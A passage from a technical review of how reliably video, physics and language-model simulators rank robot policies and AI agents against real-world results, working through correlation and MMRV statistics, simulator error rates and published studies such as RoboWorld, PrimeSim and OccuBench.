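| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.5% | 37.5% | 19.5% | 3.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 100% | 97% | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 100% | 99.5% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

Word2World reverses the two weakest agents and ties the three strongest. The violations add up to 23 points, so its MMRV is 0.046. The BehR model's only error is a tie between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, and its MMRV is 0.006. If all five agents had the same simulated rate, MMRV would be 0.425.

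More than half of Word2World's total comes from Qwen3-8B, which is tied there with an agent that is 13 points better in the real environment. The reversal of the two weakest agents adds less to the total and may be due to chance. They are ten games apart out of 200 in Word2World, a difference that could easily disappear with another set of games. The difference in the real environment is smaller but more reliable. Qwen3-1.7B won seven games there and Qwen3-0.6B won none, which would happen only about 1.6% of the time if the agents were equally good.

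Huang and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.846 for Word2World and 0.898 for the BehR model. Spearman's correlations for the five agents above are 0.783 and 0.975, so the reported figures must include other agents. These can be identified from the paper, which gives GPT-4o's success rates and the share of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B runs that reached the step limit. For the two weakest agents, this share and the success rate always add up to 100%, so all their failures were timeouts. If the same is true of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, their real success rates are 74.5% and 98.5%. Adding these three agents gives Spearman correlations of exactly 0.846 and 0.898.

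| Statistic | Five agents: Word2World | Five agents: BehR | Eight agents: Word2World | Eight agents: BehR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.783 | 0.975 | 0.846 | 0.898 |
| Kendall (τ-b) | 0.598 | 0.949 | 0.713 | 0.837 |
| MMRV | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

The BehR model's advantage in Spearman's correlation shrinks from 0.19 to 0.05 when the three agents are added, mainly because it ranks Qwen3-32B above Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o. In the real environment, those two agents do better than Qwen3-32B by 1.5 and 2.5 points, or three and five games out of 200. The BehR model still does clearly better on MMRV, which gives such small gaps little weight.

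On WebShop, which simulator looks better depends on the choice of agents. Huang and colleagues report 0.946 for Word2World and 0.958 for the BehR model, but the values for the five agents whose rates they print are 0.975 and 0.900. The BehR model reverses the order of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which are two points apart in the real environment. MMRV is very low for both simulators, at 0.005 and 0.008, so neither makes a serious ranking error among these five agents.

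### Agents of very different strength

Pearson's correlation for Word2World on the five TextWorld agents is 0.993, even though the simulator reverses the order of the two weakest agents and does not distinguish the three strongest. The correlation is high because two agents fail nearly every real game and the other three pass nearly every one. Any simulator that separates these two groups by a wide margin will have a correlation close to 1.

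A simple model shows how much the range of agents matters. Suppose that each simulated rate equals the real rate plus a random error, and that the errors have a standard deviation of e. If the real rates have a standard deviation of v, the expected correlation is roughly

r = v ÷ √(v² + e²)

With errors of 5 points, the correlation r is about 0.97 when the agents' real rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.71 when it is 5 points, and 0.37 when it is 2 points. The simulator is equally accurate in all three cases. The real rates of the five TextWorld agents have a standard deviation of about 46 points, so r would be about 0.92 even with errors of 20 points.

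A developer choosing between two late versions of the same agent is usually comparing scores that differ by a few points. A correlation measured on agents ranging from very weak to very strong is weak evidence that the simulator can detect such a small difference. *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains a video model on a robot's undirected play, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.877 on policies deliberately chosen to have a wide range of success rates. A wide range is useful for finding out whether a simulator works at all, but the correlation would probably be lower for policies of similar strength.

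Random error in the real success rates has the opposite effect and lowers the correlation. PlayWorld ran each policy 20 times on the real robot, so a policy that succeeds half the time would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Even a perfect simulator could not reach a correlation of 1 against these measurements.

### Results pooled over easy and hard tasks

Many robotics papers calculate one correlation over all combinations of policy and task. This can give a high value even if the simulator gets the order of policies wrong on every task, as in this invented example:

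| Policy | Easy task, real | Easy task, simulated | Hard task, real | Hard task, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 10% | 20% |

Policy A is better than policy B on both tasks, but the simulator ranks B first on both. Pearson's correlation over the four policy-task combinations is still 0.96, because the simulator correctly reproduces the large difference in difficulty between the tasks. Spearman's correlation is 0.60, because four of the six pairs of combinations compare the easy task with the hard one, and the simulator orders those four correctly.

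ProWorld's correlation of 0.95 covers 12 combinations of policy and task. *DreamTrue* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.937 over 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting. Each of these combinations has ten episodes, so one episode changes a success rate by 10 points, enough to reorder policies of similar strength. These correlations show that the simulators distinguish situations where robots tend to succeed from those where they tend to fail, but not how well the simulators rank policies on a given task.

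*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of training robots from videos of people. Over 16 combinations of method and task, the Pearson correlation was 0.89, the Spearman correlation was 0.85 and the MMRV was 0.06. These figures pool tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. In simulation, the methods succeeded 57% to 82% of the time at putting a mug on a plate, but only 2% to 35% of the time at fitting a ring onto a peg. Pooling affects the correlations, and it also affects MMRV, which then includes comparisons between one method on one task and another method on a different task.

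The study is also limited as evidence about simulators because it did not test the same agents in simulation and on the robot. For each combination, Xiao and colleagues trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another with real demonstrations and tested it on the robot. The result therefore shows whether the simulated pipeline ranks training methods correctly, which is useful for researchers choosing a method.

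A better approach than pooling the tasks is to calculate the correlation for each one and average the results. *Physical Canvas* (2026) does this for a model that predicts both video and touch. Training the model to predict the state of the objects as well raised the average correlation over four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885. The improvement was large on two tasks and minimal on one where the correlation was already high, a difference that a pooled figure would have hidden. Each task had nine points, but they came from only three policies, each tested on three batches of 20 scenes. The repeated batches show how much the rates vary by chance, but the ranking still covers only three policies.

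### Robot policies in the Veo simulator

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested policies for a two-armed robot on ordinary scenes and on scenes with unfamiliar features. The simulator is a version of the video generator Veo 2 that Google DeepMind trained further on robot recordings. It generates the views of four cameras, and the policy responds to them for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot succeeded.

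On ordinary scenes, the researchers compared eight versions of one policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were consistently too low. If each version attempted each combination once, a real success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the real order of two versions a few points apart would also be uncertain.

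For the unfamiliar scenes, the researchers edited the first image to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object that the robot had to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real props and tested five versions of the policy. The simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for the cloth and the soft toys. The correlation was weaker for new objects because all five versions had low success rates that differed little. The weaker correlation therefore does not necessarily mean that the videos of new objects were less accurate.

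The study also ranked the four changes by how much they reduced the success of the policy that did best on ordinary scenes. The simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce success least and new objects most. MMRV was 0.06 and Pearson's correlation was 0.86. Both figures compare the difficulty of the changes for one policy, so they are not evidence that the simulator ranks policies correctly.

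### RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest correlations for a video simulator. They tested eight publicly available policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robot trials in many places. They ran 4,186 simulations, each starting from the first images of a real trial and lasting 30 seconds. GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5 according to how far the robot got with the task. The average scores correlated closely with the leaderboard (Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970).

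Spearman's correlation fell to 0.922 when the judge gave only a pass or a fail instead of a partial score. Jeon and colleagues explain that a robot may pick up the right object and then fail because the object vanishes from the generated video. A partial score gives the policy credit for what it did before the video went wrong. With eight policies, the drop is about as large as two additional swaps between neighbours in the ranking, so it is weak evidence that partial scores are better in general. The correlation also rose with the number of simulated runs, as expected, because more runs reduce the random error in the scores.

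In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images so that the robot appeared to be in places such as a spacecraft, a mine or an operating theatre. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the simulator could test policies reliably before deployment in such places, but there were no real trials in a spacecraft or a mine for comparison. The result shows that policies that are good in ordinary rooms also get high scores in the edited scenes, which would happen even if the simulator left out everything that makes a mine difficult for a robot.

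### Uncertainty with few agents

Thousands of runs can make each agent's success rate precise, but they cannot show how the simulator would rank agents that were not tested. For that, the sample size is the number of agents. A standard method for Pearson's correlation, due to Ronald Fisher, converts r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

and calculates a 95% interval of z ± 1.96 ÷ √(N − 3), which it converts back. The intervals for an observed correlation of 0.90 are:

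| Number of agents | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 over eight policies has an interval of 0.94 to 0.998. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six RoboArena policies, and the interval for the correlation is 0.85 to 0.998. The video model in that study followed recorded actions, so the policies did not have to react to its errors. These intervals are only a rough guide because the method assumes a random sample of agents with normally distributed success rates, and researchers usually test whichever agents are available.

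The formula divides by zero when there are only three agents. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two video models using three policies on each of three tasks, with five real runs per policy and task. Even if simulated and real results were unrelated, three agents would give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven, and the right order one time in six. The higher correlation reported for the new model is therefore very weak evidence that it ranks policies better.

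Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, show how uncertain a comparison can remain after many simulated runs. They tested five robot policies for 3,876 episodes in SimplerEnv, the software version of SIMPLER, and compared the results with published success rates on real robots to see whether different starting positions would better predict the real order. One score used the benchmark's standard positions. For the other, they moved the target object to new positions and kept only those where a separate policy usually succeeded, to ensure the task was possible.

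| Score | Kendall | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Standard positions | 0.60 | 0.064 |
| Moved positions | 0.60 | 0.056 |

The moved positions have a slightly lower MMRV, but the 95% interval for the difference is −0.09 to +0.10, so either score could be considerably better than the other. The interval covers only the random error in the real success rates. It treats the simulated scores as exact and the five policies as fixed, so the uncertainty about other policies is greater.

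The Kendall correlation of 0.60 is also less informative than it looks. Five agents form ten pairs, and without ties 0.60 means that eight are in the right order and two are reversed. Of the 120 possible orders of five agents, 14 have two or fewer reversed pairs, so a random order would have a 12% chance of agreeing with the real ranking at least as well as the simulator's order does.

Developers can estimate part of the uncertainty by resampling tasks. They draw tasks at random with replacement, use the same draw for all agents in both environments, recalculate the success rates and the ranking statistic, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the statistic depends on the choice of tasks. Resampling the agents as well is unreliable with only five or so, because many samples would contain just two or three different agents. The only remedy is to test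 more agents, and earlier versions of the same agent are often easy to obtain.

### Settings that change the order

The order of agents can also depend on how developers run the test. Ide and colleagues examined LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark whose software adds technical parameters, such as camera angles, to the end of most instructions. On one group of tasks, a policy called π0 was 36.5 points ahead of another called SmolVLA-LP. When they removed the added text, without changing the policies or the simulated scenes, π0 was 12.4 points behind.

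Robot policies usually plan several actions at once, and the number they carry out before taking a new observation also affects their success rate. In SimplerEnv, the success rate of the policy X-VLA on one robot rose from 0% with five actions to 94% with 30. If developers used five actions in the simulator and 30 on the real robot, X-VLA could drop from first to last in the simulated ranking, and the drop would look like a simulator error in every statistic in this section. A difference in order is therefore evidence about the simulator only if the instructions and the number of actions are the same in both environments.

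## How errors on single tasks change the order of agents

A simulator can give the wrong verdict on many tasks and still rank agents correctly if it makes errors at the same rates for every agent. If the error rates differ between agents, the simulator can rank them wrongly even when most of its verdicts are right.

### From error rates to success rates

Let p be an agent's real success rate, s the share of its real passes that the simulator also passes, and f the share of its real failures that the simulator passes. Real passes contribute s × p to the simulated success rate q, and real failures contribute f × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

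q = f + (s − f) × p

In *DreamTrue*, Li and colleagues published counts for the video model Ctrl-World that give s = 83/96 ≈ 0.865, f = 26/144 ≈ 0.181 and p = 0.4. With these values, the formula gives a simulated success rate of 0.454, which matches the 109 passes in 240 runs.

If s and f are the same for agents A and B, the gap between their simulated rates is

q_A − q_B = (s − f) × (p_A − p_B)

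The factor s − f is Youden's index. As long as s is larger than f, the better agent has the higher expected score, however unreliable the individual verdicts are. If s is 0.6 and f is 0.4, the simulator is right on only 60% of tasks. An agent that passes 80% of the real tasks will then score 56% on average in the simulator, and one that passes 50% will score 50%. These average scores put the agents in the right order, but the gap between them is 6 percentage points instead of 30.

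### Smaller gaps need more tasks

The number of tasks needed to detect a gap between two agents grows roughly with the square of the factor by which the simulator shrinks it. The table assumes two agents 10 percentage points apart in the real environment, with success rates near 50%. The last column gives the number of tasks per agent needed to detect the simulated gap with 80% power at the 5% significance level, if the agents' results are independent.

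| s | f | s − f | Simulated gap | Tasks per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 points | 390 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 points | 9,800 |

If a simulator shrinks the gap between two agents' success rates, a test with few runs can easily rank them in the wrong order. Evaluators can often run enough simulations to make up for moderate shrinkage. When Zhang and colleagues changed a scene so that a policy's success rate fell sharply, the fall was nearly always smaller in their seven video models. For changes in an object's position, the models got the direction of the change in success rate right in only 49% to 69% of cases, with ties counted as errors.

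Each video model had only ten runs per scene, which could explain much of this result. If s − f were 0.2, a fall from 75% to 25% would shrink to one from 55% to 45%. Ten runs at each rate would show a fall 59% of the time, and 100 runs at each rate would show one 91% of the time.

### Changes in strictness that affect every agent

If developers make a judge more lenient and both s and f rise by 0.1 for every agent, each expected score rises by 10 points and the gaps between agents stay the same. If they instead change a random half of the simulated passes to failures, s and f fall by half, and so does every expected score and every gap. Neither change affects the expected order. If the simulator passes everything or fails everything, s equals f and all agents tie.

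The judge in RoboWorld may shift all policies' scores by a similar amount. Jeon and colleagues observe that it tends to score more leniently than people do but generally captures the relative trends across policies. They illustrate the leniency with examples but do not measure it for each policy. A lenient judge would help some policies more than others if it gave credit for near misses and only some policies had many of them.

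### How different error rates reverse the order

In this invented example, agent B is 10 points better than agent A in reality, but A gets the higher simulated score:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real success rate (p) | 50% | 60% |
| Real failures that the simulator passes (f) | 30% | 10% |
| Real passes that the simulator passes (s) | 95% | 90% |
| Simulated success rate (q) | 62.5% | 58% |
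| Verdicts that match reality | 82.5% | 90% |

The simulator is right far more often than the one with 60% accuracy, but it ranks the wrong agent first. Running more tasks would only make developers more confident in the wrong order, because the simulated rates would settle at 62.5% and 58%.

The error in an agent's simulated success rate is

q − p = f × (1 − p) − (1 − s) × p

The simulator overstates A's pass rate by 12.5 points and understates B's by 2 points, so it favours A by 14.5 points. It reverses the order of two agents when it favours the weaker one by more than the real gap between them. If developers know only that each score is within e points of the real rate, they can be sure of the order only for agents whose scores are more than 2e points apart.

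A simulator can produce such errors even if it treats the agents the same. Suppose it passes 60% of runs in which the robot handles the wrong object and 10% of runs in which the robot drops the right one. If 40% of A's failures involve the wrong object and the rest are drops, while all of B's are drops, then f is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, as in the table. An agent will also have a high f if most of its failures are on tasks where the simulator tends to miss failures.

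### Overrated weak policies in GroundedDream

Several studies report that simulators overrate weak agents or underrate strong ones. This pattern can occur even if the error rates are the same for every agent, so it does not by itself show that they vary. Weak agents gain more from false passes because they fail more tasks, and strong agents lose more from false fails because they pass more tasks.

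In *GroundedDream*, Ctrl-World and the paper's own video model, before its additional training, overrated the weaker versions of a policy most, which made the gaps between versions look smaller. The paper compared their estimates with success rates in LIBERO, which is itself a physics simulator, on two bowl-placing tasks and one task with a stove and a coffee pot, using 50 matched starting states per task. After the additional training, the paper's model gave estimates closer to LIBERO's success rates.

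In another experiment, one fixed policy attempted two bowl tasks with the bowl in familiar positions and in positions outside the range used for the additional training. Each percentage comes from 25 runs:

| Task and bowl position | LIBERO | Unaligned model | After additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, shifted | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
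| Task 2, shifted | 68% | 88% | 76% |

In the second row, the policy never succeeded in LIBERO, so every simulated pass was false, and the unaligned model's f was 0.36. Constant error rates could explain both of that model's results on task 1. With an f of 0.36 and an s of about 0.71, the model would overrate the policy by 36 points in the shifted positions and underrate it by 8 points in the familiar ones.

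The policy's success rate in LIBERO was 68% on the tasks in both the first and last rows, but the unaligned model scored it at 60% on the first and 88% on the last. Constant error rates cannot explain this difference so easily, though with 25 runs each, the evidence that the rates differed between tasks is borderline.

Part of the optimism comes from the classifier that judges the videos. On 500 videos from LIBERO itself, it labeled 24 of 224 failures as successes and 8 of 276 successes as failures. Even with perfect video, a policy that always failed would score about 11%. The remaining 25 points or so of the 36% probably come from the video model, although the classifier may make more errors on generated video.

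### Underrated strong policies in PrimeSim

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight robot policies with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%. Each policy started from the same 300 states in LIBERO, again the reference, and in two video models. PrimeSim, their own model, ranked all eight correctly and was within 7 points of LIBERO for every policy. Errors of up to 7 points can reverse the order of two policies that are less than 14 points apart. PrimeSim still ordered the three strongest correctly, although they were only 3 points apart, so its errors on them must have been similar.

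The comparison model, Wan2.2-FT, is a general video generator fine-tuned on LIBERO recordings. It had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and underrated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Davies and colleagues point out that its errors grow with the policies' competence, which makes it a poor tool for choosing between good policies. The last column below shows what a simulator would give if it missed 18% of every policy's successes and never passed a failure.

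| Success rate in LIBERO | Score in Wan2.2-FT | Score with s = 0.82 and f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | 64.8% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

Wan2.2-FT ranks the best policy last of the three, but by only one run out of 300. Each of its scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the same error rates for all three policies, plus chance, could explain the results. Wan2.2-FT still missed many successes, since it must have marked at least 55 of the best policy's 255 successful runs as failures.

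### Evidence that error rates vary

*DreamTrue* allows a more direct test because Li and colleagues published both the counts of correct and false passes and a line fitted to the success rates of the 24 groups of runs. The reference was RoboTwin, another physics simulator. If s and f were the same in every group, the fitted line would have a slope close to s − f and an intercept close to f.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
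|---|---|---|
| s − f, from the counts | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 0.919 | 1.032 |
| f, from the counts | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Value of the line at zero | 0.087 | −0.009 |

Calculated from the published correlations, the standard errors of the slopes are about 0.12 for Ctrl-World and 0.06 for DreamTrue. The slope is about two standard errors above s − f for Ctrl-World and nearly four for DreamTrue, so the error rates almost certainly varied between groups. Errors must have been rarer in groups where the policy nearly always passed or nearly always failed, and more common in groups with mixed results. This variation helped by keeping the gaps between groups nearly at full size. But the groups differ in task as well as policy, so the result does not isolate the effect of a policy's strength.

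Li and colleagues report that Ctrl-World overestimated success most clearly in the groups with low success, where it showed the task being completed after a failed grasp. The fitted line is likewise 8.7 points too high for a policy that never succeeds, but less than 1 point too high for one that always does.

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest sign that error rates can differ enough between policies to reverse their order. They compared five policies' success rates in RoboTwin with those in each of seven video models. DreamDojo had the lowest correlation with RoboTwin, averaging −0.307 over 20 tasks. Equal error rates across policies, combined with chance, could bring the average close to zero but would rarely make it clearly negative. If the tasks were independent and the two sets of results unrelated, the average would have a standard error of about 0.11. DreamDojo therefore probably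 tended to score the weaker policies higher.

The false-pass rate can also be higher for stronger agents. In TextWorld, Word2World passed 36% of the games that Qwen3-1.7B failed in the real environment and all 26 that Qwen3-8B failed there.

The three robot studies use physics simulators as the reference, so they do not measure how those simulators differ from real robots. If a physics simulator shrinks the real gaps between agents to 0.8 of their size, and a video model shrinks the simulator's gaps by the same factor, the video model will show 0.64 of the real gaps. This assumes that the video model's errors do not depend on whether the physics simulator was right.

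### Why simulators miss failures

The usual explanation for false passes is that video models learn mainly from successful demonstrations, which rarely include the mistakes a weak policy makes. Yang and colleagues give an example from MiraBench in which the instruction describes a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows the robot lifting it. They attribute this to an expectation of success learned in training, and the example is consistent with that explanation but does not test it.

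In the first half of a real-robot experiment by Xu and colleagues, the version of Ctrl-World trained only on successful demonstrations predicted an image closer to success for all 15 failing action sequences. Adding 24 altered sequences that had still succeeded to the training data did not change this, but adding 90 real failures as well reduced the number to 6. The improvement therefore came from the failures, at least for this one task of moving a cup.

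Including failures in the training data is not always enough, because how the model learns from them also matters. In Xu and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, the original data already contained failed attempts, and using these more often in training barely changed the share of failures that the model predicted would succeed (78.3%, compared with 79.5%). In *GroundedDream*, a training method called Self Forcing used the same recordings as the paper's own method, including failed runs, but its area under the ROC curve on recorded actions was 0.70, compared with 0.71 for the unaligned model and 0.85 for the paper's method.

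*GroundedDream* also suggests that errors build up because models train on real images but must continue from their own generated ones. One version of the model added both failed runs and training on its own generated images, which raised the area to 0.79, but the effects of the two changes cannot be separated because they were made together. The paper did not use this version to score policies, so it is unclear how much either change would reduce the overrating of weak policies.

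In *DreamTrue*, Li and colleagues trained their model on altered actions and rewarded it for videos that a second model classified as free of defects. In 160 test videos, the share with implausible contact between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%. But they compared the final model's policy scores only with those from Ctrl-World, which differs from it in many other ways, so the improvement in those scores cannot be attributed to this training.

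In text environments, a missing rule can have a similar effect. For example, the prompted ALFWorld simulator accepted the invalid command "put". Long and colleagues tested only one agent on ALFWorld, so the effect on a ranking is unknown.

Nobody has tested why Wan2.2-FT underrates strong policies. The judge, an image classifier trained on LIBERO frames, may be part of the reason, because it may not recognise a completed task in a distorted generated frame. PrimeSim used the same kind of judge but lost far fewer successes, so video quality probably matters too.

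## What changes with another simulator or with real users

An agreement figure describes one simulator. A team that switches to another simulator, or releases its agent to real customers, needs to know which conclusions still hold. Researchers have tested this by changing the simulator while keeping the agents and tasks the same, or by replacing simulated customers with people.

### Three robot simulators and one set of real runs

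*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three physics simulators against the same set of real-robot tests. The agents are five vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Three are from the π0 family and two from GR00T. They attempted nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: altered lighting or image quality, different object positions, reworded instructions, and unfamiliar objects. For each policy, task and kind of change, the researchers ran 20 attempts in each simulator and 5 on the real robot.

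The table gives the Spearman correlation between simulated and real rankings, followed by MMRV, which weights ranking errors by the real gap between policies.

| Kind of change | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.60 / 0.046 | 0.00 / 0.188 | 0.70 / 0.102 |
| Object positions | 0.90 / 0.008 | 0.80 / 0.016 | 0.30 / 0.056 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.60 / 0.042 | 1.00 / 0.000 | 0.20 / 0.226 |
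| Unfamiliar objects | 0.70 / 0.023 | 0.50 / 0.035 | not tested |
| Average | 0.70 / 0.030 | 0.575 / 0.060 | 0.40 / 0.128 |

REALM has the best averages, but its lead over VLA-Arena comes entirely from the first row. Over the other three rows, VLA-Arena has the higher average correlation (0.77 against 0.73) and the lower average MMRV (0.017 against 0.024). Both simulators ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, which was correct for three of them, so a team that only wanted the best policy would have chosen the same one with either simulator.

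The real-world ranking is itself uncertain. With nine tasks and five attempts at each, a real success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of policies of similar strength. SIMPLER covered only seven of the nine tasks, so its figures are harder to compare with the others. SIMPLER's developers reported better results, but they used older policies and other tasks, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

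The study also measured which changes did the most damage. For each policy, it calculated

sensitivity = (highest success rate − success rate under this change) ÷ (highest success rate − lowest success rate)

where the highest and lowest rates are taken over the kinds of change. The least damaging change scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1. The averages over the five policies are:

| | Lighting and image quality | Reworded instructions | Object positions | Unfamiliar objects |
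|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

On the real robot, every policy did worst with unfamiliar objects, and REALM reproduced this. In VLA-Arena, every policy did worst when object positions changed. Developers who relied on VLA-Arena would probably have collected more training data with varied object positions, although unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem on the real robot. The study concludes that simulators which rank policies well also tend to show the right weaknesses, but the evidence comes from three simulators.

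The simulators differed in their objects as well as in their physics and images. The choice of object is unlikely to explain the differences in ranking, at least on the task that matched least well across simulators, putting a banana in a box. When the researchers replaced the banana in REALM with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog, success rates changed but the order of the policies did not.

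These tests used a slightly modified version of REALM. The original position test moved only the surrounding objects, so a policy could succeed by repeating a memorised movement. The researchers changed it to move the object the robot had to handle. Another team would need to make the same change before relying on the 0.90 figure for object positions.

### Fine-tuning policies before a simulated test

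A policy trained on real images may fail in a simulator just because the rendered images look different. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM, retested them there, and compared the new results with the real-world results.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of policy rankings | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Pearson correlation of success rates | 0.785 | 0.878 |
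| MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Average error in sensitivity | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Agreement improved even though some policies got worse. On a block-stacking task, for example, the π0 policies succeeded less often after fine-tuning than before.

More demonstrations did not always improve agreement with the real robot. Five per task improved several of the measures, and ten gave the best agreement overall. With 20, the policy ranking was still reasonably accurate, but the policies' sensitivities to changes such as a reworded instruction matched the real robot less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and so reacted less to such changes.

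Ten may not be the best number for other policies. The researchers compared the amounts using the same five policies and the same real results, so the figures for the best amount are probably somewhat optimistic. Fine-tuning also changes the agent, not the simulator, so a team that fine-tunes only one candidate, or uses different amounts of data for each, could change the candidates' ranking.

### Video models compared in GigaWorld-1

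*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares learned video models as replacements for real robot tests. Much of its evidence comes from a 2026 competition with over 100 teams. Policies acted in the submitted video models for 20 to 30 generated segments per episode. Annotators compared each episode with the real run and gave it 2 or 3 if the outcome was correct and 0 or 1 if it was wrong, with the higher score in each case going to the better video.

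Ma and colleagues used these scores to test automatic measures of video quality. Across submissions, the human scores had a correlation of 0.88 with a measure of whether objects keep their appearance, and −0.45 with a measure of background stability. A model that generates a frozen image has a perfectly stable background, but it is useless for testing policies because its output doesn't respond to the robot's actions. Some of the 0.88 correlation arises because the human score includes a point for video quality.

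They then trained several video models on the same data and compared them on the average of six automatic measures. The larger version of their own model, GigaWorld-1, scored 0.683, compared with 0.612 for Cosmos-Predict2.5 and 0.595 for Wan 2.2. The paper's headline improvement of 14.9% is relative to Wan 2.2, and the improvement over the stronger Cosmos model is 11.6%. Neither figure measures agreement on policy success. One of the six measures, which compares written descriptions of the generated and real videos, correlated with the human scores at just 0.11.

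In a smaller but more relevant test, Ma and colleagues compared success rates in GigaWorld-1 and three competition models with those of the real robot on four tasks, including folding a paper box and pouring fries. Two of the competition models tended to overestimate success, while GigaWorld-1 was closer to the real rates. The choice of video model therefore affects how good a policy looks. The results are broken down by task, not by policy, so they don't show whether that choice also affects which policy looks best.

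### Eight agents in three simulated workplaces

In OccuBench, a language model plays the software that an agent would use at work, such as a hospital's patient system or a company's ticket system. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, created 382 tasks in this way, covering 100 kinds of professional work. They ran eight agents on all of them with three different language models as the simulator:

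| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
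| Average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

The Gemini and Qwen simulators ranked 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order. Hu and colleagues describe the other four pairs as mid-ranked agents with small gaps between them, but only two pairs fit that description. Kimi K2.5 was 10.2 points ahead of MiniMax M2.7 in the Gemini simulator and 2.3 points behind it in the Qwen simulator. Qwen 3.5 Plus went from 7.3 points ahead of GLM-5 to 2.3 points behind it. With 382 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7 switched order.

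Success rates were far lower with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, although GPT-5.2 was the best agent in all three. Hu and colleagues give three examples of what went wrong, all with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent:

- In an emergency department, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. The simulator listed two empty rooms that were not in the task description. The agent used one of them and failed.
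- In a support team, the agent had to pass an urgent ticket to a database specialist. The simulator's list of available staff left out the only suitable person, so the agent assigned the ticket to a manager.
- In a shop, the agent had to authorise the return of a damaged product. The simulator refused because the 30-day return period had expired, a check that the task did not call for.

The first example is clearly a simulator error, but the other two are less certain. According to the published transcripts, the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and the missing specialist was tier 2, whereas with the Gemini simulator it had asked for tier 2 or above. In the shop, the order record gave a delivery date in 2023 and a 30-day return period, so a real system might also have refused. The study included no real hospital, support or shop system, so such cases can be checked only against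 the task description.

The low success rates also partly reflect how Hu and colleagues chose the tasks. They used the Gemini simulator to create the tasks and removed any that no run solved there. A task solvable in one simulator may be impossible in another, which would lower success rates even if the second simulator were just as realistic.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings, citing the 24 matching pairs. But in the table, the GPT-5.2 simulator agrees with the Qwen simulator on 23 pairs and with the Gemini simulator on 21, with one tie in each case. Agreement on the order of agents therefore barely distinguishes the simulator that Hu and colleagues reject from the two they accept. The differences between these agents may be large enough to show up even in a poor simulator, or all three simulators may share some errors.

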